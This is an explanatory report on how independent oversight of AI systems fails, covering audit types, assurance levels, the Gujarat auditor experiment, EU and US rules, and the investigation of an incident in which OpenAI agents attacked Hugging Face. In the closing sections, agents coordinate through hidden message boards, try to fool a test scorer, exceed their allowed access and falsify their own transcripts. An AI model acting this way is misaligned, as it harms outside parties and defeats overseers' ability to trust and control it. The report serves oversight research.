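# How Oversight of AI Systems Fails: Selective Results, Altered Evidence, Self-Certification and Symbolic Oversight

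## What independent oversight of an AI system consists of

Independent oversight of an AI system means that people outside the control of its maker and operator examine the system, and that their findings can affect decisions about it. The usual argument for it is about incentives. A company that wants to release a product also judges when it is safe enough to release, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) describes the resulting pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early. Outsiders also bring different expertise. Before some recent releases, British and American government institutes tested the models and found safety problems, which the developers then fixed.

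### Evaluation, audit and investigation

Evaluators typically evaluate a model by giving it a series of questions or scenarios and analysing its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). They may test what the model can do, such as help with hacking, or whether it lies or does things nobody assigned to it.

An audit checks a system or a company against a stated requirement. According to *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2020), the international standards bodies' vocabulary for this work, someone has to define the requirements before the audit starts so that the auditor can obtain the relevant information. This makes an audit precise but narrow. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) note in *Outsider Oversight* that an audit's scope does not always allow a view of a system's wider effects on people. Verification is narrower still, because it confirms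 only whether one particular claim is true.

An incident investigation starts with something that went wrong and looks for its causes. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), the main goal is to prevent future incidents, which requires finding the technical and organisational causes of past ones. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists what an investigator is likely to need when the system is an AI agent, meaning one that takes actions to complete tasks with little supervision: activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the agent's tools. In 2026, OpenAI's internal agents broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, documented the incident, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

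### First, second and third parties

Suppose a vendor sells a tool that scores job applications, and an employer uses the scores to decide whom to interview. In a first-party review, the vendor's own staff test the tool. In a second-party review, the employer tests it before buying, or hires a firm to do so. In a third-party review, the tester is an organisation that is independent of the vendor and has no interest in the tool as a buyer or user.

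Hired consultants are hard to classify. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, a consultant whom the vendor controls is still doing first-party work. Raji and colleagues observe that some people would call a hired consultant a third party, while others would deny that the work is external oversight because the audited company pays for it. HireVue, which makes hiring software, had the consultancy ORCAA audit it, and Raji and colleagues cite the conflicted reporting on that audit as evidence that a company can manipulate a consultant's work when publication goes through the company. Even regulators are hard to classify. ISO/IEC lists consumer-protection regulators as second parties because they represent users, whereas Raji and colleagues count the US Food and Drug Administration as a third party when it audits a medical AI tool.

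The label "third-party", as people use it, is weak evidence of independence. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, require that evaluators can use their own judgement and publish without undue influence, run and repeat the tests, and keep doing so over time. Taking part in an evaluation does not by itself meet these requirements. In a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents, Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote test tasks on fraud and phishing and translated data into Kiswahili, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and there is no record of Kenya running a model itself. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, replace the yes-or-no question of independence with a three-part grade.

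### Who does this work in late 2026

AI companies run their own evaluations and often publish results in a "system card" when they release a model. Brundage and colleagues want company boards to receive the full, unredacted audit report and the public to receive a summary. The board's main role in their scheme is to read that report.

Andrew Freedman, who heads the non-profit Fathom, estimates that only a few dozen organisations worldwide do this work outside the AI companies. METR, also a non-profit, assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements giving METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire access to some of its internal resources for their work. Anthropic has chosen Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded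 evaluator.

Government institutes in Britain and the United States test models before release, and ten such institutes belong to an international network that runs joint exercises. Regulators are still setting terms for outside evaluators. In *Call for participants* (2026), the European Commission's AI Office asked experts how independent these evaluators should be and what qualifications they should have. Journalists and academics usually work without privileged access, and their work is not conventionally called auditing, though Raji and colleagues credit such outsiders with some of the most striking discoveries of bias and harm.

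Most independent oversight remains voluntary for the largest developers. NPR reports that the EU's AI Act recommends third-party evaluators but does not require them. An Illinois law of July 2026 will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits, but only from 2028.

### The steps of a review

A review begins with appointing the reviewer and agreeing on what they can access. The reviewer then collects evidence, judges it and reports, and a decision follows. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed version of this process in a proposal for licensed outside bodies that would check AI systems.

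The first decision is whether a particular use of an AI system needs an outside reviewer. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the same model may draft emails and screen job applicants, and only the screening may warrant outside review. The next decision is who selects and pays the reviewer.

The reviewer then writes a plan before any testing begins. The plan names the question, the version of the system, its intended use, the people it affects, the methods and the evidence needed. It also sets the scope of the review, which is the systems, dates, records and questions that the review may cover. A vendor that objects to a request for records proposes an alternative, and an arbitrator decides if the vendor and the reviewer cannot agree.

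Evidence about a hiring tool is split between the vendor, which knows how it built and tested the tool, and the employer, which knows whom it turned down and who complained. Sometimes nobody kept records. Reviewers should separate what passed, what failed and what they could not assess. Kalkar and colleagues want "insufficient evidence" to count as a proper result, because otherwise a company could fare better by withholding records than by handing over unfavorable ones.

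The report has several versions. The vendor and the body that supervises reviewers get the full report. The employer gets a version that covers how the tool performs in the employer's own setting but leaves out the vendor's trade secrets, and the public gets a statement of what the review covered, its result and its limits. The vendor can dispute the findings or fix the tool. The reviewer then tests it again and checks whether any repair introduced new faults. After that, someone with authority over the tool decides whether it stays in use. The findings apply only to the version and setting reviewed, so an updated model needs a new review.

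### Where each failure occurs

The hypothetical vendor runs five fairness tests on its tool. Four show hardly any difference between groups of applicants. The fifth shows that, among equally qualified applicants, the tool recommends 30% of those under fifty for interview and 12% of those over fifty.

| Failure | Step | With the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certification | Appointing | The vendor declares the tool fair, and the employer accepts this in place of an outside check. |
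| Scope too narrow | Agreeing access | The vendor agrees to a review of differences by sex and rules out questions about age. |
| Selective results | Collecting evidence or reporting | The vendor presents four tests and leaves out the fifth. |
| Altered evidence | Collecting evidence | Someone changes the 12 to 28, or the vendor submits a repaired version while the employer goes on using the old one. |
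| Missing authority trail | Collecting evidence | No record shows who allowed the tool to reject applicants automatically, or within what limits. |
| AI self-review | Judging | The reviewer relies on the model inside the tool to judge whether its own scores are fair. |
| Retaliation | Reporting | The vendor dismisses an engineer who mentioned the fifth test. |
| Symbolic oversight | Deciding | The reviewer reports the gap but cannot stop the tool's use, and the employer carries on. |

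Selective results and altered evidence are easy to confuse, but they require different checks. If a vendor runs five tests and reports only four, the reported figures are all true, and a reviewer who repeats those four tests will confirm them. Only a complete list of the tests the vendor ran will show that one is missing. If someone falsifies a score, the list of tests will still look complete, so the reviewer has to check the score against the original output or run the test again.

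A self-certified tool may be fair, but nobody outside the vendor has verified that it is. With symbolic oversight, the older applicants can still be denied interviews even if the evidence is complete and the reviewer's judgement is correct. A reviewer who has the formal power to stop the tool but only ten minutes to read the file is in much the same position.

All of these are failures of oversight, which differ from failures of the AI system. A tool that marks down older applicants has failed as a hiring tool, but if a reviewer finds this and the employer stops using it, oversight has worked. Oversight can also fail when the tool is harmless, for example if a vendor doctors its test record. Both kinds of failure occurred together in a case that Raji and colleagues describe. Commercial face-recognition systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times more often than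 white men. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tested such systems but missed this for years, because it did not measure differences between demographic groups until 2019.

Having no oversight is different from having oversight that fails. If nobody appointed a reviewer, there is no review to fix, and that may be reasonable for a tool that drafts emails. Self-certification is in one respect worse than saying nothing, because a buyer may take the vendor's declaration as evidence of a check that never happened.

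### Four levels of assurance

Even an honest audit can justify only limited confidence, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which state how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. They designed the levels for companies that develop frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than about a year behind the best. The levels do not cover a vendor that builds a hiring tool on another company's model, but Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of such a vendor is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model.

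| Level | Length and rough cost | What a reader may conclude | What the audit can still miss | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Standard tests of one system turned up no glaring problem. | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | Achievable, with early pilots complete |
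| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Direct evidence supports the claims in the areas the auditor sampled. | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, given investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The conclusion is very likely true, including about the company as a whole. | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself, or collusion between several parties | Uncertain; possibly early 2027 |
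| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The conclusion holds even against a well-resourced company trying to cheat. | Evasion techniques that even the designers of the checks do not know | Uncertain; possibly late 2027 |

The paper describes the cost figures as very uncertain, and its dates for the top two levels assumed that large investments would begin soon. It considered neither level feasible as of January. It recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

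The gap between the two lowest levels matters most to readers today. At AAL-1, the auditor largely accepts the company's statements without checking them. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks, which is much weaker than saying it cannot. At AAL-2, the auditor reruns a sample of the company's own evaluations and checks that the audited model is the one in use. This is the first level at which an audit is expected to catch cherry-picked results. Ruling out deliberate deception requires AAL-4. No level measures whether anyone acts on the findings, so a high AAL does not protect against symbolic oversight.

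Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of a risk report by Anthropic among the first AAL-1 audits. Much current work is briefer than AAL-1 assumes. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, got four business days with an OpenAI model before release, according to NPR. OpenAI's November agreements come closer to AAL-2 in some respects. Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months, with access to training data and unreleased models and the chance to question researchers. But the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An AAL-2 audit would include that check, at least for the areas it sampled.

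## Deciding who reviews: self-certification and paid auditors

There are four ways to review the hiring tool. Its developers can test their own work, or a separate team inside the company can do it. The vendor can hire an outside firm. Or someone else, such as a regulator, can choose and pay the reviewer. Independence increases in that order because the vendor has less power to reward reviewers for favorable findings or punish them for unfavorable ones.

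| Who reviews | Who appoints and pays | What speaks for it | What can bend the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The people who built the system | The maker | They know the system and can start at once. | They are judging their own work. |
| A separate team in the same company | The maker | It has full access and some distance from the product. | The same executives set its budget and can overrule it. |
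| An outside firm | The maker | It brings fresh expertise and has a reputation to protect. | It wants the next contract. |
| An outside reviewer | A regulator, a group of buyers or a common fund | The maker cannot replace it or cut its fee. | It still needs the maker's cooperation, and it may try to please whoever appointed it. |

An internal team can have real influence. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling its most dangerous models, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, which senior leadership can reject. A board committee oversees these decisions. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that monitors the promises OpenAI made when it restructured, the committee's chair testified in court that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no pushback. The committee belongs to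 the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent. Every director on that board except the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, also sits on the company's board, so the committee is not very separate from the company it oversees.

Hiring an outside firm makes a review more independent, but the developer keeps a good deal of control. Brundage and colleagues found that AI developers who let outsiders see non-public information usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public. The developers can substantially influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor publishes.

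### The case for self-certification

People who defend self-certification argue that the maker knows the system best and can check it quickly and cheaply, without revealing its secrets to anyone.

Expertise is the most intuitive of these arguments, but knowing a system well does not guarantee good judgement about it. Before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation the agents were running. According to Not For Private Gain, they advised that stopping it "was not required". OpenAI realised that its models were behind the attack only after Hugging Face had disclosed it. Outsiders might have made the same mistake, but the maker is also not the expert on every danger. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework says that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, so the company needs government help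 on that subject.

A better argument against audits is that they are slow. Even the lightest audit in Brundage and colleagues' scheme takes weeks, and OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it was releasing models more often than ever. If every update had to wait for a full audit, the audits would probably become a formality. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that auditors examine slow-moving things, such as a company's governance, in depth at intervals, and return after a major release or a serious incident. Automated monitoring would cover the parts that change quickly. This would answer most of the objection, though the monitoring tools need further development.

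How much the cost argument matters depends on who is paying. A company that trains frontier models can easily afford the price that Brundage and colleagues estimate for a basic audit, but the same price could put a small firm whose product drafts emails out of business.

Secrecy is the weakest of the four, at least for large developers. Companies already show confidential material to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security testers they hire to attack their systems. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which describes how the company meets new AI laws, lists outside audits and certification of its information security. A company that opens its security controls to outside auditors cannot easily argue that confidentiality rules out an outside safety review. For material more sensitive than a security policy, such as the details of a model's training, Brundage and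 colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read it on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement.

Self-certification therefore seems reasonable where mistakes do little harm, are easy to see and are easy to reverse. Someone who buys an email tool finds out within days whether it writes bad emails. If the hiring tool rejects a 55-year-old, she sees only her own rejection and cannot compare the rates for older and younger applicants. A case like hers needs an outside reviewer, and the next decision is whether the vendor may choose that reviewer.

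### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on that decision comes from industrial pollution in India. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) reported a two-year experiment they ran with the environmental regulator of Gujarat state. Since 1996, the state had required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm that the plant chose and paid.

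The system had many formal safeguards. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and fresh certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Yet the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

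The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put about half of them under new rules and left the others under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
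- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

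Late in the second year the colleges also made back-checks at plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. For particulate matter, a common air pollutant, the auditors there had reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, but 59% were above it in the back-checks. The auditors had also reported 73% of readings just under the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), compared with 19% in the back-checks. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

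The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%, or 23 percentage points, but did not end them. For particulates, 39% of the auditors' readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the back-check readings.

The terms of the job explain most of the difference in reporting, rather than the new rules attracting more honest auditors. Some firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year (nine in the first year and fifteen in the second), and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when it worked under the new rules.

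Pollution fell too. About six months after the last audits, average readings at the plants under the new rules were 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. (A standard deviation measures how spread out the readings are.) The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, mainly in water pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues connect this with the regulator's practice of keeping its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had used such penalties on about a tenth of the plants, cutting off their water or power.

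Because the four changes were introduced together, the experiment cannot separate their effects. Reported pollution under the new rules jumped when accuracy pay began, which is some evidence that the pay helped, but that comparison was not randomised. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants chose their own auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, whatever the back-checks found, and without back-checks a plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor.

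### What carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors. But the conflict of interest surely applies to AI, because an auditor hired by the developer also wants to be hired again. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar pattern in credit ratings, where researchers compared an agency that charges the companies it rates with one that charges investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the agency that charges companies had more business at stake.

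Gujarat already had certification, rotation and the threat of striking off, yet its auditors still fabricated readings, which is also a warning about relying on credentials. Brundage and colleagues propose accreditation for AI auditors, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. These measures are sensible but may not be enough. Two of their other proposals are closer to what the experiment changed: standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the company.

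The price test and the back-check both apply easily to AI audits. If an audit costs less than the tests it supposedly included, someone probably skipped some of them. If each visit has a one-in-five chance of being back-checked, an auditor who falsifies results on ten visits has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of avoiding every check. Repeating a test could give a cleaner comparison for AI than for chimney smoke, which changes from day to day. A second tester can run the same questions on the same version of a model, provided the developer has kept that version and grants access to it.

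Other parts of the Gujarat system transfer badly to AI. A pollution audit measures pollution by an agreed method and compares the result with a legal limit. For many AI risks, neither the limit nor the method exists yet, so two honest auditors can disagree and a back-check cannot show which is wrong. Random assignment also needs a pool of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while only a few dozen organisations in the world evaluate AI models from outside. Many of those organisations specialise in one kind of risk.

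AI audits would also cost much more. In the first year, plants under the new rules submitted 163 audits, which cost the central fund roughly $150,000 at the exchange rate of the time. That is half the low estimate for one basic audit of a frontier AI company. A common fund for AI would need far larger contributions, perhaps through a levy on developers. It would also need a regulator willing to act on bad reports, since the plants presumably cleaned up because they expected penalties.

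Independent pay would not protect an AI reviewer from pressure by the party it audits. Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?* takes the Gujarat study as an analogy and describes a small test in which one AI model audited another's decisions. In each of the 150 cases, the evidence fell slightly short of what the rules required. When the audited model could reply to the auditor's first verdict, the auditor changed an unfavourable verdict to a favourable one in 12% of cases, although the reply contained no new evidence. When the audited model could not reply, the auditor made no false approvals in 25 cases. Reminding the auditor to stay independent cut the 12% rate to 4%. This is one blogger's run on deliberately borderline cases, so the exact rates mean little, but the auditor had no fee or future contract that could explain the result.

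### Self-certification in the EU

The EU's AI Act allows self-certification for most of the systems it classes as high-risk, a category that includes AI for hiring, education, migration and access to essential services. Under this procedure, called internal control, the provider (the Act's term for the maker) assesses the system without any outside reviewer. It checks its own quality management, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark.

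There are exceptions. A provider of a biometric system, such as remote face recognition, may use internal control only if it has fully applied the EU's official technical standards. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an assessment organisation that a member state has approved for the task. AI inside products such as medical devices goes through the product's existing safety procedure, which often also involves a notified body.

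The provider also decides whether its system is high-risk in the first place, and this earlier decision may matter more. Under Article 6 of the Act, a system in one of the listed fields is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for a human assessment. The provider has to write down its reasoning before selling the system and show it to the authorities if they ask. If it decides that the system is not high-risk, it avoids the requirements for high-risk systems, including internal control.

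A system that profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate them, always counts as high-risk in these fields. The exemption therefore would not cover software that scores applicants, such as the hiring tool in the running example, though it could cover software that converts CVs into a common format.

The Act as adopted in 2024 also required providers who used the exemption to register their systems in an EU database. Digital Policy Alert reports that a 2026 amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the registration requirement. The European Commission has drafted guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. Clearer guidelines would make a wrong classification easier to challenge, but someone outside the company would still have to check the classification.

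None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed fields, but the amending regulation delayed them when it entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the listed fields and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports. Until December 2027, the Act does not require the hiring-tool vendor even to certify itself.

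### Outside auditors in American law

Three American states have passed laws for developers of the largest AI models, but only Illinois requires an outside audit. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and disclose how much outside evaluators helped assess a new model. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar transparency duties. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the three laws as very similar, with the Illinois audit requirement as the prominent exception.

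Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A company that becomes a large developer later has 90 days to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini. Developers must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what they publish.

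That right of access is an improvement over California and New York. But the developer still hires the auditor, the arrangement that produced false reports in Gujarat. The penalties are also modest. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law, and can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. A single AAL-2 audit would probably cost at least as much as the fine for a first violation, so the fine might give a developer that thought only about money little reason to pay for a thorough audit.

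The law may still have effects well beyond Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three states have together created a national standard in practice, because developers offer the same models across the country.

In early June 2026, the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI, and Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had a bipartisan draft bill called the Great American AI Act. OpenAI published its own plan, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), the same week. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI's plan would turn recent and pending state laws into federal law, and it names the Illinois bill among them. The plan also calls for a stronger CAISI, the government institute that tests AI models, as the main federal body for frontier AI safety. Neither the draft bill nor OpenAI's plan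 is binding, so in December 2026 a developer's firm deadline for an outside audit comes from the Illinois law.

### Who writes the standard

The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has complied with the law's framework requirements, and the developer writes the framework. A developer can therefore make an audit easier to pass by promising less. Not For Private Gain accuses OpenAI of something close to this. It argues that OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 is a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework, and lists four differences, which are the first four rows below.

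| Subject | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models at the most dangerous level | OpenAI halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. | OpenAI does not deploy a model while the remaining risk is unacceptable. There is no duty to halt development. |
| Outside testing | OpenAI "will work with" third parties if it thinks a release warrants this and testers are available. | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts. |
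| Safety Advisory Group | The group approves threat models and judges whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether safeguards suffice. | The group's recommendations inform decisions "as available and appropriate". |
| Models that only OpenAI uses | The rules cover major internal agents, and models in development at the most dangerous level. | The rules cover internal use in some cases, for the risk that models get around oversight. |
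| Manipulation of people | OpenAI handles this outside the framework. | The framework includes it, with an approach that OpenAI calls exploratory. |
| Size of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |

The critics are right about all four, but the contrast on outside testing is smaller than they suggest, because the older document also lets OpenAI decide whether a release needs outside testers. They also leave out the last two rows, where the newer document is broader. The most serious difference is on halting development. The newer document describes its top level for cyberattacks in nearly the same words as the older one but omits the instruction to stop.

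OpenAI (2026) describes the relationship differently. It wrote in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks and includes practices that go beyond the law, while the newer document applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties. This description is fair, since the older framework stayed in force. But the newer one is the framework that OpenAI designates for California's law, and Not For Private Gain points out that breaking it exposes the company to penalties there. The promise to halt development appears only in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI wrote as a voluntary policy.

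In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework and had paused some training, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework*. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI rated its new model Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, the most dangerous level in the framework and the first such rating it had given. In the same post, it judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. It had already restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August, after setting new safety requirements.

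So one company wrote the threshold, tested the model, set the conditions for resuming work and decided that it had met them. That doesn't mean the decision was wrong. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development for weeks, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. But the Preparedness Framework of April 2025 only promised to specify a safeguards standard for the Critical level. An outside auditor working from that text could have confirmed that OpenAI paused its training, but would have had no published standard for judging whether the safeguards were good enough to start again.

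## Agreeing what the reviewer may see and publish

A reviewer needs access to the evidence as well as a clear standard. Before the review starts, the reviewer and the developer agree on the kind of access, the systems and dates in scope, the time allowed, where the reviewer works, whether the reviewer may ask for more, and who controls publication. The developer can refuse any of this unless a law gives the reviewer a right to it.

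A single bad term, such as too little time, can spoil a review. By April 2025, OpenAI was giving safety testers only days with a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, which relays a Financial Times report. A tester can run a prepared set of questions in a few days but has little time to follow up a strange answer.

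### What queries alone cannot establish

Charnock, Williams and colleagues note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) that most outside reviewers of frontier models have worked through an API, which lets them send a model questions and read its answers. This can be a good way to test a model, though some questions require more access. Using only the API, a reviewer of the hiring tool could submit two hundred pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's age and compare the scores.

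Access to a model's internals can include its weights, earlier versions from training and its raw reasoning, the text it writes for itself before it answers. A reviewer who sees only the answers may find that a model broke a rule, but not whether the model recognised this. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported that in the Hugging Face incident, the raw reasoning showed that agents often knew the attack was outside their task.

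Documents record what happened before the reviewer arrived. Querying the hiring tool, however many times, would not reveal that its vendor had run a fifth fairness test and left it out of the presentation.

Staff can mention things a reviewer would not have thought to request. Several OpenAI researchers told the Hugging Face investigators that the models involved had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May 2026, two months before the attack.

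A reviewer who only sends queries also learns little about the company's own systems. In June 2026, METR reviewed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through an API (METR, 2026). The access was generous for such a review, since it included the raw reasoning and a version of the model without its usual guardrails. About two weeks later, agents running on that model inside OpenAI joined the attack on Hugging Face. The model's answers could not have shown METR what OpenAI's network would let such agents reach, or whether anyone would notice. METR had looked into the question of detection at Anthropic in March, when one of its researchers spent three weeks there testing some of the systems that monitor the company's internal agents. The researcher found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic did not know about.

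### How METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, some of which were accidentally impossible to solve. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 figured out how to exchange messages and began looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

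Two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, investigated the incident with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions:

- which models took part
- what instructions the agents had
- what they did, in order
- how they reasoned
- whether they concealed their actions
- whether they collaborated
- whether the test itself contributed

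OpenAI asked for the last question. The other six resembled questions that METR had proposed in an earlier post about such investigations. The agreement left out three other questions from that post: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, and the company's own investigation and repairs.

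OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. It told the investigators that a model had first gained administrator access to an internal system on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. Checking whether 26 June was the first time was out of scope. Nearly all the records the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. The period excluded the earlier message boards and the agents' continued intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

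The investigators could read the agents' logs only in OpenAI's San Francisco offices, according to The Indian Express, which reprinted a New York Times report. The original plan allowed two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

| Visit | Material | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 agent transcripts and 150,000 message-board entries. On request, OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and, late on the last day, the full set of 1.2 million entries. | Nothing with confidence, because they did not know how OpenAI had selected the records |
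| 5–6 August | The same records, with more time and more explanation from staff | A better picture of the agents' reasoning, and strong signs that most of the relevant transcripts were missing |
| 15–16 August | About 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search and partly overlapping with the first set | How the agents had organised their joint projects, and that some had falsified parts of their own transcripts |

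On the second visit, the investigators tested whether their records were complete. They took 100 messages at random from the message board, of which 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face. They searched the 285 or so transcripts for the agents that had written those 15 and found only three. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and traced a quarter of them. Allowing for missed matches, it estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. With the larger set from the third visit, the share rose to just over 90%.

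OpenAI might never have supplied that larger set. The investigators had proposed broader data on 3 August, but offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the gap in their report. OpenAI accepted because collecting the data would have taken much longer. It changed its mind after receiving a draft in which the investigators warned that they might be missing important events. This sequence suggests that the investigators' right to describe the gap publicly gave OpenAI a reason to supply the data.

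The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had published a list of what a full investigation needs. Investigators should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Ideally, they could also retrain a model without some of that data to see whether its behaviour changes. At OpenAI, the investigators got the transcripts and interviewed nine researchers in some depth. They could not run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. Unlike reviewers with ordinary query access, they knew a great deal about what the agents had done but could not test what the model would do next time. They also had far more text than three people could read and left most of the analysis to AI agents.

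Having reviewers read records on site protects sensitive material, but they lose access when they leave. Working away from OpenAI's offices, the investigators pieced together a message from two fragments while writing up one episode, but they could not check it against the records.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. Citing intellectual property, it limited the published report to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, while the private report to OpenAI contained over a hundred. The investigators paraphrased some of the others. They state on the first page that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the text notes it. The text notes that some details of how the main model was trained and used are missing. OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone, and the investigators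 made changes in response.

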